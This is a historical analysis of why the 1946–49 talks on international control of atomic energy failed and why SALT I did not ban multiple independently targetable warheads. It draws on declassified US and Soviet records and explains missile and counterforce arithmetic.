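Gromyko presented the Soviet plan on 19 June 1946. Baruch's team did not want to reject it openly so early, so they soon told journalists anonymously that the United States could not accept it. In October the UNAEC's Scientific and Technical Committee reported that it had found no technical reason why control should be impossible. The disagreement was over who would control what, and in which order.

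Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, criticised the American position in a letter to Truman that became public in September. He argued that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Baruch wanted it to give up both at the start. The Americans would then decide whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe agree that this amounted to a hidden American veto, since the United States could have learned a good deal from the first survey and then withdrawn.

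Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, attacked the plan before the General Assembly on 29 October, which surprised American diplomats who had found him conciliatory when he arrived. On 30 December the commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. (Zaidi and Dafoe at one point say this vote took place in the Security Council.) The vote had little practical effect because the Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council.

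The Security Council sent the matter back to the UNAEC in March 1947. In June Gromyko proposed an international commission with the right to inspect atomic plants periodically, but countries would still have owned the plants. The Americans insisted on international ownership. The UNAEC's second report, in September, did not resolve the dispute, and the UNAEC acknowledged the stalemate in its third report, in May 1948.

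### What Stalin's files show

The best Soviet evidence comes from cables between Stalin and Molotov in the last three months of 1946. The historian David Holloway describes them in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (2020).

On 12 October Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, complained to Molotov and Beria that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to oppose any verification. On 28 October Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. On 7 November Molotov reported that the Americans were criticising the Soviet proposals for leaving out control, and asked to add inspection bodies under the Security Council. Stalin approved this two days later, commenting that inspection of atomic energy should be permanent, while inspection of general arms reductions would be temporary.

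So Stalin was prepared to accept inspection at least in words, but the correspondence does not show whether he would have accepted inspectors at an actual plant. Skobel'tsyn and Molotov both based their arguments on how the Soviet position looked to others, and inspectors answerable to the Security Council would have been subject to a Soviet veto. Holloway concludes that the two men paid careful attention to the talks but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or even desirable. Stalin wanted a bomb, and in the meantime he used a reasonable-sounding counterproposal to try to stop the Americans from gaining politically from theirs.

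In November 1946 the American ambassador in Moscow told a Soviet deputy foreign minister that Truman was interested in control of atomic energy, and asked to see Stalin when he returned from holiday. No agreement followed. Two years later Soviet officials drafted instructions on a proposal for quotas to limit how much atomic material each country produced. In the draft, which is in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, they considered quotas useless without a ban on the weapons themselves, which had been Gromyko's position in June 1946.

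### Would Stalin have refused any terms?

Holloway quotes Gromyko's judgement that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb. Gromyko had led the Soviet side in the talks, so he was well placed to know. But he was recalling this forty years later, and he immediately added that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up his weapons. This leaves open what Stalin might have done if he had believed Truman would.

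The crash programme is stronger evidence, but it proves less than people sometimes think, because a government can build a weapon and still be willing to trade it away, as the Americans said they were. The programme does show that Stalin would not depend on an agreement. He also opposed foreign missions on Soviet territory, which every American plan from Bush's of November 1945 onwards required.

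He had a practical reason for this as well as a love of secrecy. American planners in the late 1940s struggled to choose targets in the Soviet Union because they knew so little about it. One plan of January 1946 named 17 cities. International inspectors would have found the atomic plants, and their reports could have told American bombers where to go. Zaidi and Dafoe treat this as a basic obstacle, because inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked like a mortal threat to the Soviets. The force of this argument depends on the Soviet Union having no bombs of its own, since a country that could retaliate might have feared inspectors less.

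### Did the American terms invite refusal?

Oppenheimer thought the Baruch Plan was a negotiating position rather than a basis for agreement. He accepted that Soviet non-cooperation was an essential part of why no agreement was reached. But according to Summerscales, he also criticised his own government for failing to deal with Soviet leaders directly and for preaching openness while guarding its secrets. Wu similarly argues that the Americans relied too heavily on a technical plan and paid too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed.

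There is good evidence that Baruch did not try very hard to reach an agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe report that he and his team regarded their plan as the most the United States could safely offer, and preferred no agreement to a weaker one, because they expected America to stay ahead for decades. The consultants behind the Acheson–Lilienthal Report had taken more care not to offend the Soviets. According to OSTI's *international control*, a US Department of Energy history, they deliberately left out penalties to avoid suggesting mistrust.

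Stalin might still have refused to sign the consultants' version. Summerscales writes that the Soviets were cautiously interested in it before they rejected Baruch's, but cites no Soviet source. One objection to Baruch's plan in *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, was that the Americans could go on making bombs through most of the transition. The same objection applied to the consultants' plan.

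Both criticisms can be right. Baruch's terms may have been unacceptable to any Soviet government, and Stalin's government may have been unwilling to accept any offer at all.

### Secrecy and half-hearted support

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure of international control "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. They think clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have saved it. They describe American support for international control as often tenuous and sometimes cynical. Byrnes set up Acheson's committee partly to keep atomic diplomacy inside the State Department and away from Congress. Some officials supported talks because the public liked them, and expected they could blame the Soviet Union when the talks failed. By mid-1946, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, the administration had given up hope and was negotiating for propaganda.

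The Soviet government was doing much the same, but this evidence is weaker than it seems, because governments that negotiate for show can trap themselves by making offers they would be embarrassed to withdraw. Something similar may have happened to Baruch, who attached so much public importance to abolishing the veto on punishment that he left himself little room to compromise.

Secrecy distorted American judgement. Groves based his twenty-year estimate partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's good uranium, so outsiders could not check it. Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard expected a Soviet bomb much sooner, but security rules kept them from arguing their case widely. The January 1946 war plan called for 196 atomic bombs when the United States had only a handful, and Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 to learn how few there were. The American copy of the Hyde Park agreement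 went missing after Roosevelt's death. Stimson asked the British for another, and Churchill sent a photograph of the agreement in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

Secrecy probably did encourage delay, because a government that expects its monopoly to last twenty years will see little harm in waiting. But reliable news of the Soviet programme might not have encouraged agreement. Several American generals and writers in these years favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had the bomb, and Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that such news could have strengthened the case for war.

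Their overall verdict needs some caution because they rely heavily on one American history, Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon*, and acknowledge that there is much less work on the Soviet side. It is also easy to call a failure "overdetermined" in hindsight. They do name some changes that might have led to a different result, such as Stalin's death in the autumn of 1945, which is easy to imagine because he was ill at the time. But that example changes the Soviet government rather than the timing of negotiations.

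### Was there an opportunity in 1944 or 1945?

A lost opportunity requires, first, that someone had worked out terms that would have stopped the weapon, and nobody had. Bohr proposed a way to begin talks, and Stimson proposed a deal without safeguards. The detailed American plan came only in March 1946. Secrecy partly explains the delay, since few people could work on the problem before Hiroshima.

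On the second condition, Washington was clearly unwilling in 1944, when Roosevelt refused even to raise the subject. It was more open in September 1945, when Truman was undecided and important members of his cabinet favoured approaching the Soviet Union. Stalin's attitude is unknown. The best reason to think he might have been more flexible before August 1945 is that he had put much less into the bomb by then. But Bohr expected the Americans to finish the weapon for use in the war, so Stalin would have had to rely on their promise to give it up afterwards.

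Verifying an agreement would have been easier in one respect, because the Soviet Union had no large atomic plants to hide. But Stalin would have had to admit foreign inspectors to confirm that.

As time passed, the United States used the bomb, Stalin began his crash programme, and relations between the allies got worse. The two governments may well have lost a chance to discover each other's intentions while it was still easy to ask, but that is much less than losing a treaty. An agreement in these years seems unlikely, though this is the period we should be least confident about, because nobody made the approach and the Soviet cables that Holloway describes come from 1946.

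### 1946

In 1946 both governments proposed detailed terms, but neither would accept the other's. The Americans would not destroy their bombs before inspection worked, and Stalin would not open his country to inspection while they kept them. Starting the UNAEC six months earlier would not have resolved this conflict over who would make themselves vulnerable first. By September 1945 the United States already had the bomb, and the Soviet crash programme to build one was already under way.

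Delay may have made the Americans less generous. Between the cabinet debate and Baruch's speech, news of the spy ring broke and George Kennan, an American diplomat in Moscow, sent Washington his influential "Long Telegram" arguing against cooperation. Truman and Byrnes grew steadily less willing to make concessions. The United States could therefore plausibly have made a better offer in the autumn of 1945, but there is no similar evidence that Stalin would have accepted it. We can be fairly confident that incompatible interests explain the failure of 1946 much better than delay does.

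### 1947–1949

By 1947 some of the strongest American supporters of control had given up. Oppenheimer met Baruch's successor, Frederick Osborn, to ask that the United States withdraw from the talks. The Soviet proposal for periodic inspections had narrowed the gap a little, but the two sides still disagreed about ownership, the veto and the order of steps.

Verification was also getting harder, because inspectors would have had more past production to account for in both countries. The United States had 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and about 50 a year later, and from June 1948 the Soviet Union was running a reactor built to make plutonium. But this difficulty did not cause the talks to fail, since they never reached the stage of inspections.

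The Soviet test of August 1949 is very unlikely to have ended a chance for agreement, because no agreement was within reach in the years just before it. The test may even have removed one obstacle. Zaidi and Dafoe think a bargain would have been easier between two countries of equal strength, and after 1949 both at least had bombs to give up. The United States responded to the test by developing the hydrogen bomb.

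## What did multiple warheads change, and why did a ban depend on stopping the tests?

The talks on atomic energy broke down before anyone had to inspect anything. But a ban on MIRVs had to stop the tests before they were finished, because each side could watch the other's missiles in flight but could not look inside them once they were deployed.

### From launch to target

An ICBM's main engines burn for only the first few minutes of a roughly half-hour flight. The warhead then coasts through space and falls on its target inside a reentry vehicle, a shell that protects it from heat as it passes through the atmosphere. Where it lands depends almost entirely on its speed and direction when it leaves the rocket.

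A MIRVed missile has an extra final stage, called the bus, with its own guidance system and small thrusters. Once the main engines have burned out and the nose cone has come off, the bus sets a course for the first target and releases one warhead. It then changes speed or direction slightly, releases the next, and so on. The changes can be small because the warheads still have most of their journey ahead of them. Changing a warhead's sideways velocity by 50 metres per second moves its point of impact by tens of kilometres. The fuel on the bus limits how far apart the targets can be.

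Some earlier missiles also carried several warheads but could not aim them separately. The American Polaris A-3, launched from submarines, scattered three over a single target. Engineers called this a multiple reentry vehicle, or MRV. It spread the damage over a city and gave the defence more to shoot at, but it was little use against silos far apart.

Each Minuteman III would carry three warheads and each Poseidon, the new submarine missile, as many as ten, according to a press article filed with *Memorandum for the Record from L. K. White*, a CIA document. The American government planned to convert 31 of its 41 Polaris submarines, which had 16 missiles each, to carry Poseidons. At ten warheads per missile, those 31 submarines could have carried 4,960 warheads, more than the 4,206 that the entire American force of missiles and bombers could have delivered in an initial strike in mid-1969.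 The government could therefore more than double its warheads without building new submarines or silos, and a treaty that counted only launchers would not have stopped it.

### How missile defences and MIRVs encouraged each other

The main public reason for American MIRVs was the anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system that the Soviet Union was building around Moscow. John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, explained the reasoning at the hearings for the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Diplomatic and Strategic Impact of Multiple Warhead Missiles* (1969). Soviet interceptors carried large nuclear warheads, and one explosion might destroy several American warheads travelling close together, as MRVs did. Engineers therefore wanted to spread the warheads out, which led to work on aiming them separately.

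More warheads also use up the defender's interceptors. Suppose a country has 100 interceptors that never miss, and an enemy fires 150 missiles at it. With one warhead on each missile, 50 get through. With three on each, 350 do, and the defender would need another 300 interceptors to bring that back down to 50. CIA analysts reported in August 1970 that the Soviets had cut back their plans for Moscow's missile defences. As Burr recounts in *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (2001), the analysts thought the Soviets had probably realised that a determined attack could overwhelm the system.

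MIRVs threatened missiles in silos, so they also gave each government a reason to defend its silos with ABMs. But an ABM system that protects silos may also protect some cities, or look as if it could be extended to do so, and the other side then wants more warheads to be sure of getting through. Smith's *NSSM-28 Report* (1969), an interagency study he sent to Kissinger in May, describes this cycle. In it, supporters of a MIRV ban argued that if both sides gave up ABMs, or kept very few, neither would need MIRVs to get past them.

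Opponents of a ban drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts, arguing that if both sides had MIRVs, each government would see that missile defence was hopeless and stop trying to build it. Negotiators would also accept that nobody could count warheads, which would leave them less to argue about. The first prediction was reasonable. In 1972 the two governments agreed to keep ABMs to a very low level, while the United States was already deploying MIRVs. That doesn't show MIRVs caused the agreement, since the American ABM system was also short of support in Congress.

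The 1972 treaty ruled out a large Soviet defence, which had been the best public argument for MIRVs, but the United States had other reasons for wanting them. According to Smith's report, it wanted them to cover the growing number of targets in the Soviet Union. The agencies listed MIRVs and better accuracy among the steps intended partly to limit damage to the United States in a nuclear war and to bring about a more favourable outcome. A warhead does not need great accuracy to get past interceptors and hit a city, but the new guidance systems were much more accurate than the old ones. An official public release had described the new weapons as "far better suited for destruction of hardened silos than existing warheads".

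### The chance of destroying a silo

Attacks on an enemy's weapons, as opposed to its cities, are called counterforce. Whether a warhead can destroy a silo depends mainly on two distances. The lethal radius, *R*, is how close the warhead must explode to destroy the silo. It grows with the power of the explosion and shrinks as the silo gets stronger. The other distance, *C*, measures accuracy. It is the radius of a circle around the target within which half the warheads land, and engineers call it the circular error probable. The standard formula for the chance of destroying the silo is:

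*P* = 1 − 0.5^((*R*/*C*)²)

The formula assumes that warheads scatter around the target with errors that follow the same bell curve in every direction. If the lethal radius equals the circular error, the chance of destroying the target is one half, by the definition of *C*. If the lethal radius is twice as large, the chance is about 94 per cent.

Accuracy matters much more than explosive power. The lethal radius grows roughly with the cube root of the power, so doubling the radius takes a warhead eight times as powerful. Halving the error raises *P* by the same amount. This made MIRVs a threat to silos, because better guidance can make up for each small warhead being less powerful than a single large one.

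### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that each side has 1,000 missiles in silos and each warhead has a 60 per cent chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. That chance corresponds to a lethal radius about 1.15 times the circular error.

With one warhead per missile, an attacker who fires everything destroys 600 silos. He then has no missiles left and the victim has 400, so attacking silos makes his position worse.

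With three warheads per missile, the attacker can send two to each silo. That takes 2,000 warheads, or 667 missiles. A silo survives only if both warheads fail, which happens 16 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.4), so the attack destroys 840 silos. The attacker has 333 missiles left and the victim has 160.

| | Missiles fired | Silos destroyed | Attacker's missiles left | Victim's missiles left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
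| One warhead per missile, one aimed at each silo | 1,000 | 600 | 0 | 400 |
| Three per missile, one aimed at each silo | 334 | 600 | 666 | 400 |
| Three per missile, two aimed at each silo | 667 | 840 | 333 | 160 |

Before MIRVs, each missile fired destroyed 0.6 of an enemy missile on average. With MIRVs, it destroys about 1.3, or 1.8 if the attacker sends only one warhead to each silo. The side that fires first therefore destroys more missiles than it uses, and each side knows that the other can work this out. In a crisis, both have a reason to fire before they lose their missiles.

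The same example gives some support to an argument against a ban. According to Burr, Kissinger told Nixon in May 1969 that a ban would leave the United States with fewer warheads to retaliate with after a Soviet attack. In the example, the victim's 160 surviving missiles carry 480 warheads with MIRVs, compared with 400 if neither side has them. The victim can still do terrible damage, but it must decide whether to retaliate while the attacker has about 1,000 warheads in reserve instead of none.

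### What the example leaves out

The biggest omission is the rest of each side's forces. Submarines at sea were very hard to find, and some bombers could take off before an attack arrived. Losing every Minuteman missile would therefore not have disarmed the United States. The agencies estimated that American submarine missiles alone could kill 29 per cent of the Soviet population in retaliation, and bombers alone 30 per cent.

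By the count in Smith's report, land-based missiles carried nearly four-fifths of Soviet warheads in mid-1969 but about a quarter of American ones. Counterforce weapons of equal quality would therefore have endangered the Soviet force much more. But Soviet missiles were larger and could eventually carry more powerful MIRVs, which gave Americans as well as Soviets a reason to want a ban.

The example also assumes that the victim waits. A government that saw an attack coming could launch its missiles before the warheads landed, and the attacker would hit empty silos. The possibility of such a launch would make a first strike less attractive, but the agencies thought the policy dangerous. Leaders would have only minutes to decide on limited information, or would have to delegate the decision in advance, and a false alarm could start a war.

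Missiles can also break down in flight. If one in five does, the chance of destroying a silo with one warhead falls from 60 to 48 per cent, and two warheads per silo destroy about 730 silos instead of 840. The first explosion over a silo may also destroy or deflect the second warhead. Planners could not be sure of any of these numbers. The State Department's *Changing US-Soviet Strategic Relationships* (1967) treated the hardness of silos and the accuracy and reliability of missiles as open questions.

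But an ABM system too thin to stop 1,000 missiles might stop many of the 160 left after a first strike. The agencies thought the combination of accurate MIRVs and large city defences was especially dangerous, because a country with both might hope to destroy most of the enemy's missiles on the ground and shoot down many of the rest.

### What each side could see

A MIRV test is hard to disguise. Radars can follow the bus as it changes speed between releases, count the objects that leave it and estimate where each will fall. But once the missile is in a closed silo, satellite photographs can't show whether it carries one warhead or three.

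American intelligence agencies assessed the problem in a special estimate of 18 July 1968, a month before the first American MIRV test. According to Kieninger's summary, the agencies could detect Soviet flight tests but would not later be able to tell a MIRVed missile from an ordinary one.

Smith's report gave more detail the following May. The United States would almost certainly notice the Soviets developing an accurate MIRV for their ICBMs at least a year before it entered service, provided they tested it over its full range, as most of the experts thought they must. The report gave the Soviets an even chance of developing MIRVs for submarines unnoticed. Once they had developed either kind, American sensors could not detect its deployment.

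On-site inspection could have shown what a missile carried only if one country let the other remove the missile's cover and look. The agencies thought the Soviet Union would very probably refuse, and the House Committee on Foreign Affairs noted that even the United States might be reluctant. A single inspection would not have been enough, because crews could change the front end of a missile after the inspectors left.

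A ban on deployment alone would therefore have rested almost entirely on trust. Each side could check a ban on flight tests, which would also discourage deployment, assuming that no government would rely on a weapon it had never properly tested.

### Would a ban on tests have been enough?

Some witnesses before Congress thought American surveillance was so good that a test ban would carry virtually no risk. Others described ways the Soviets might cheat. They might fly a MIRV but release only one warhead. They might test deep inside their own territory, where American sensors would detect only part of the flight. Or they might release clouds of chaff, metal strips that confuse radar.

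Because of these possibilities, the subcommittee concluded that a simple promise to stop would not be enough, and that the two sides would also need agreements on how they conducted all their missile tests. The agencies had reached a similar view and wanted any ban to cover the bus, every kind of multiple warhead, and warheads that could steer themselves. Such rules would have dealt with much of the possible cheating. For instance, a test with only one warhead would still have been a violation if the missile carried a bus.

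A test ban had to cover MRVs because the Soviet Union was already testing multiple warheads on its largest missile, the SS-9. Between August 1968 and May 1969 it flew the missile seven times with three warheads. None of the flights showed that the warheads could go to separate targets, and many in the intelligence agencies thought this was an ordinary MRV. Some Defense Department officials thought it did the same job as a MIRV, which was possible in principle if the spread of the warheads happened to match the spacing of American silos. Foster told Congress that he could not rule out that the Soviets could already deploy it, but that he knew of nobody in the intelligence agencies who believed they had finished testing.

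In a minority view in Smith's report, some officials went further and believed that a country could develop a MIRV without any tests the United States could detect and identify, contrary to the intelligence estimate and past Soviet practice. They admitted that this would cost more, carry greater risks, and leave the country less confident in the result.

That loss of confidence matters a great deal for an attack on silos. Suppose the warheads in the example above miss by twice as much as their designers expected. The chance of destroying a silo with one warhead falls from 60 to about 20 per cent. The same 667 missiles then destroy about 370 silos instead of 840, and the victim has some 630 missiles left. A leader would be reckless to start a nuclear war with a weapon whose accuracy the designers had calculated but not tested. A country that wanted MIRVs only to hit cities in retaliation could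 manage with much less testing, but its force would also threaten silos much less.

For this reason a well-drafted test ban would probably have protected against the most dangerous use of MIRVs, though it could not have guaranteed that no MIRVs existed. But the side under threat has to judge what its opponent *might* have, and a cautious general will not assume that the enemy's secret weapon works badly. A ban that made a first strike too risky for the Soviet Union might still have left American planners worried enough to want MIRVs of their own.

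Precautions against cheating could also have undermined the ban. The agencies suggested that, if a treaty prohibited MIRVs, the United States might deploy Minuteman III and Poseidon with single warheads and convert them quickly if the Soviets broke the agreement. Soviet observers would then have seen missiles designed for MIRVs going into silos and submarines, with no way of telling how many warheads each carried. The agencies recognised that such precautions might provoke the Soviet Union to take its own or to abandon the treaty.

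### Why the test schedule became a deadline

The United States expected to complete 14 of its 52 planned MIRV flight tests by 1 June 1969, and the rest would take about another year. A ban would become useless once commanders trusted the weapon enough to deploy it, but nobody could say which test would bring them to that point. It might come before or after the last scheduled flight. In October the subcommittee found no firm evidence that either side had reached that point, but thought very little time was left.

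Negotiating rules detailed enough to make a ban reliable would take time, and the tests would continue during the talks. Smith's report therefore raised the possibility of suspending tests during the negotiations. But a suspension without enough rules would leave room for cheating, and negotiating those rules might be as hard as negotiating the treaty itself.

The deadline also differed for the two sides. The agencies thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to have a MIRV fit for use against silos before 1972. After the American tests ended in 1970, the United States could still have watched for a Soviet test programme, while the Soviet Union would have had to rely largely on trust that the Americans were not deploying a weapon they had already perfected. The subcommittee thought this problem was manageable, because Soviet officials could follow American newspapers and congressional debates,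 and would notice the absence of the test firings that normally continue after a missile enters service. Deploying the American Minuteman III with a single warhead would have weakened that reassurance somewhat.

Delay also affected the bargaining. The agencies warned that MIRV might be a "wasting negotiating asset". The United States could offer to suspend its tests in return for limits on Soviet missiles, but each successful flight left it with less testing to suspend.

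## Why did SALT I not ban multiple warheads?

President Lyndon Johnson approved the American MIRV programme in January 1965. Seven years later, the weapon was finished and the SALT I agreements placed no limit on it. The United States offered the Soviet Union a ban only once in those years, in April 1970, and attached a condition that American officials expected the Soviets to refuse. Most of the argument about a ban took place in Washington.

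### The Johnson years

Johnson announced the MIRV programme without naming it. Kieninger recounts that officials justified it as insurance against Soviet missile defences and as a cheap way to add warheads. The State Department and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara opposed it because they expected the Soviets to copy it, while the Joint Chiefs pressed McNamara to speed it up. In January 1967, State Department experts suggested a ban on testing new weapons. Johnson's government was also trying to freeze the number of missiles, but it could hardly pursue a freeze convincingly while developing MIRVs.

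The Soviet government caused some of the early delay. Johnson proposed talks to Aleksei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, that month, and Kosygin agreed in principle. But when they met at Glassboro, New Jersey, that summer, Kosygin changed the subject whenever Johnson brought up strategic weapons, because his colleagues in Moscow had not authorised him to negotiate. He did not agree to more concrete talks until June 1968.

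By then Johnson and his Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, seemed willing to support a MIRV ban. They left it out of the American negotiating position because they expected the military to resist, and McNamara's successor, Clark Clifford, also opposed it. Instead, they instructed the delegation only to refer to Washington any Soviet proposal to stop testing or deploying MIRVs. Kieninger thinks this would have let Johnson overrule the Joint Chiefs later. It also meant the Soviets would probably have had to raise the subject first.

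The United States flew its first MIRV test on 16 August 1968. Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia a few days later, and the talks did not open. Johnson kept trying to arrange a summit even after Richard Nixon won the November election, but Nixon told the Soviet leaders that he would not be bound by anything Johnson signed. Clifford predicted that a new administration might need a year to get back to the same point.

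The Nixon administration spent nine months of 1969 preparing for the SALT talks, according to State Department historians, and the talks opened only in November. Some of this work repeated what Johnson's officials had already done. In May 1969, an official who received draft guidelines for the talks found them almost word for word the same as those of September 1968, according to a memorandum on the website of the NRO, the agency that ran American spy satellites.

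### Seven tests flown and 21 to go

In April 1969, Senator Edward Brooke, a Massachusetts Republican, urged Nixon to propose to the Soviet Union an immediate moratorium on MIRV tests. Kissinger advised against it on 23 May, arguing that it would limit Nixon's options.

Kissinger sent Nixon a broader memorandum on arms limits the same day. Burr writes that Kissinger objected in it even to a ban on missile defences, because a ban would make Soviet retaliation more destructive and might weaken a president's resolve in a crisis. In the memorandum, published by the National Security Archive, Kissinger also compared the effect of arms limits to wartime rationing, when people buy everything they are allowed whether or not they need it. He worried that a treaty might make a larger Soviet force look legitimate. Someone who thought this way would want to keep an American technical lead even if the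 Soviets gave up their missile defences.

By June 1969 the United States had flown seven MIRV tests with Minuteman missiles and planned 21 more over the next year. (Smith's higher count, 14 out of 52, presumably includes Poseidon tests.) At an even pace, the Air Force would have flown about 16 of its 28 tests when talks opened in November, and 24 or 25 by the following April, when the two sides first exchanged proposals. The time spent preparing for the talks therefore left the United States with many fewer tests it could offer to cancel.

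### Stop where we are

Smith sent his "Stop-Where-We-Are" proposal to William Rogers, Nixon's Secretary of State, on 9 May. Both countries would stop adding ICBM launchers and would give up MIRVs, mobile ICBMs and missile defences. Smith argued that each side already had enough missiles to retaliate after an attack. For the United States, the agreement would halt a rapid Soviet build-up, and if the Soviets built no more missile defences, the main justification for American MIRVs would disappear.

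ACDA forecast that, without a ban, each of the largest Soviet missiles, the SS-9s, would carry eight warheads. A force of 400 SS-9s could then aim 3,200 accurate warheads at the Minuteman silos. Nixon had announced an ABM system called Safeguard in March, partly to protect those silos, but it would have only a few hundred interceptors. Kieninger reports that ACDA's forecast helped to win over two members of Kissinger's own staff, Helmut Sonnenfeldt and Laurence Lynn.

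At a National Security Council meeting on 18 June (Kieninger dates it a day earlier), Nixon called the proposal a gimmick that might be useful as propaganda, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*. The minutes are rough notes, but they show fairly clearly why the military opposed a ban.

Nixon asked General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, whether it would bother him to stop testing for a year. Wheeler said it would, because the United States could not yet be satisfied with its own MIRVs, while the Soviets might be satisfied with theirs. He argued that the Americans would then be stuck with single warheads. This argument was weak because the Pentagon's research director knew of nobody in the intelligence agencies who believed the Soviets had finished testing.

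Nixon then asked whether MIRVs mattered mainly because they could hit additional targets. Wheeler said yes, and added that Minuteman III would be accurate. David Packard, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, also opposed a ban because it would limit targeting, though he thought one might be combined with limits on ICBMs. This demand for more targets was a much more serious obstacle to Smith's plan than Wheeler's fear of falling behind. Smith was offering to remove the Soviet defences that MIRVs were supposed to overcome, but the Joint Chiefs wanted the extra warheads anyway.

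They also argued about cheating. Packard said that the Soviets could deploy MIRVs secretly but the Americans could not. Smith questioned this, asking whether the United States would see the Soviets' final test firings. Wheeler answered that the Soviets could test on a shorter-range missile. Smith also asked whether both countries would be better off with MIRVs in ten years. He answered that both would be worse off because Soviet missiles could carry more.

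Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, was less opposed than Wheeler. He told the meeting that one could argue a ban would affect both sides about equally. Soon afterwards, his *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Laird to the President's Assistant* suggested discussing whether the United States could "under some circumstances, eventually accept a MIRV ban". This wording stops short of acknowledging that a ban was in the American interest, which is how Kieninger describes it. By September Laird opposed a ban because he doubted that the United States could monitor Soviet work on missile defences.

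Officials were still divided on 17 July. The Pentagon's international office wanted to begin the talks by exploring Soviet views and preferred more limited proposals, as did the Joint Chiefs, while ACDA and the State Department wanted to negotiate a comprehensive limit from the start, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting*. Four days later, Nixon decided against Smith and told him to find out what the Soviets intended without presenting the full range of American options.

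### Was the delay deliberate?

Nixon had other reasons to go slowly. In February 1969 he told Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, that the start of arms talks would depend on progress in political disputes, and he particularly wanted Soviet help in ending the Vietnam War. In October Kissinger told Laird that Smith's idea of a moratorium would "run counter to that other game we are playing".

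Kissinger was also trying to prevent a ban. When the CIA found the first signs of a Soviet MIRV programme in June, he considered this a "massive problem" because it would strengthen the case for stopping both sides. On 24 October Nixon told him that MIRVs were the only issue on which "we really want to hold the line".

Nixon and Kissinger would therefore probably have refused to offer an acceptable ban in the spring of 1969 as well. Postponing the talks from Johnson's presidency to Nixon's may have mattered more, because Johnson might have agreed to a ban. Even that is uncertain, since he had not yet been willing to confront the Joint Chiefs.

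Paul Nitze, who represented the Pentagon on Smith's delegation, had different aims. He wanted the Soviets to scrap many of their land-based missiles so that Minuteman would be safer. He did not rule out a MIRV ban, but he was more interested in winning public support for new weapons such as mobile missiles. *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975* (Cornell University Press), by Nitze's biographer, contrasts him with Nixon and Kissinger, who wanted an agreement as part of their policy of détente, or better relations with Moscow. Nixon did not trust Rogers or Smith, so he asked Nitze to report to him privately on anything Nitze disapproved of, but Nitze declined.

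Neither delegation mentioned MIRVs during the first round in Helsinki, which ended on 22 December. Smith's instructions prevented him from doing so.

### Choosing a position for Vienna

The next round of talks was due to begin in Vienna in April 1970, about two months before the American MIRV tests were scheduled to end. Participants in a London conference in November 1969 already knew that testing would finish in June 1970, according to IAI (1969), an Italian institute of international affairs. But they thought deployment would begin in 1971 at the earliest, which may have made the matter seem less urgent.

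Even supporters of a ban were prepared to wait. On 13 March Ronald Spiers, who ran the State Department's office for political and military affairs, recommended a MIRV ban and very low limits on ABMs. But he added in *Preferred Limitations in SALT* (Spiers, 1970) that Nixon did not have to decide before the Vienna talks. The delegation could ask what the Soviets thought about MIRVs while it worked on a simpler agreement to limit missile numbers. Spiers reasonably wanted to stop the SS-9 force from growing as soon as possible, but on this schedule the delegation would still have been asking for Soviet views on MIRVs when the MIRV tests ended.

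Congress was more impatient. That spring the Senate voted 72 to 6 for Brooke's resolution, which called for an immediate halt to deploying offensive and defensive strategic weapons. The resolution did not bind Nixon, but it made going to Vienna without some proposal on MIRVs awkward for him.

On 27 March Kissinger (1970), in *National Security Decision Memorandum 49*, asked officials to work out four options. Only one included a MIRV ban.

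| Kissinger's name for the option | Letter in Kieninger's account | Missile defences | MIRVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | A | Safeguard level | Permitted |
| Comprehensive I | B | None, or capitals only | Permitted |
| Comprehensive II | C | None, or capitals only | Banned |
| Reductions | D | Capitals only | Permitted, with large cuts in missiles |

Kieninger writes that Nixon at first favoured option D but then let Kissinger decide, and that Kissinger chose option B and offered the Soviets a MIRV ban. That cannot be right as it stands, because option B permitted MIRVs, so the ban must have come from option C. The American offer also proposed cutting missile launchers by 100 a year, which resembles option D, so Nixon most likely authorised C and D as alternative packages.

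Kieninger's order of events is also doubtful. He writes that Nixon took a position at a meeting with the delegation on 11 April, but the Nixon Library dates the decision memorandum for the Vienna talks to 10 April.

### The two proposals

The United States and the Soviet Union each proposed to ban MIRVs that April, but on different terms.

| | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Flight tests | Banned | Allowed |
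| Production | Allowed | Banned |
| Deployment | Banned | Banned |
| On-site inspection | Required | None |

The American terms, which banned testing and deployment but not production, would have preserved an American lead. By the time negotiators could have completed a treaty, the United States would have finished or nearly finished its tests. It could have kept making MIRVs and storing them, while the Soviets, who had never flight-tested one, could not have begun testing. If the treaty had later collapsed, the United States could have deployed its MIRVs quickly, but the Soviets would have needed years of testing. A more respectable reason for leaving out production was that neither side could see inside the other's factories.

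The Soviet terms would have let Soviet engineers test until they caught up, while stopping the Americans from deploying the weapon they had almost perfected. Without inspectors, the United States could hardly have checked either part of the ban.

Each side offered to give up the activity it needed least. Both proposed to ban the deployment of multiple warheads, which was the hardest activity to check from outside. Neither government offered to ban flight tests without requiring on-site inspection, although several groups of American officials and advisers thought such a ban would work.

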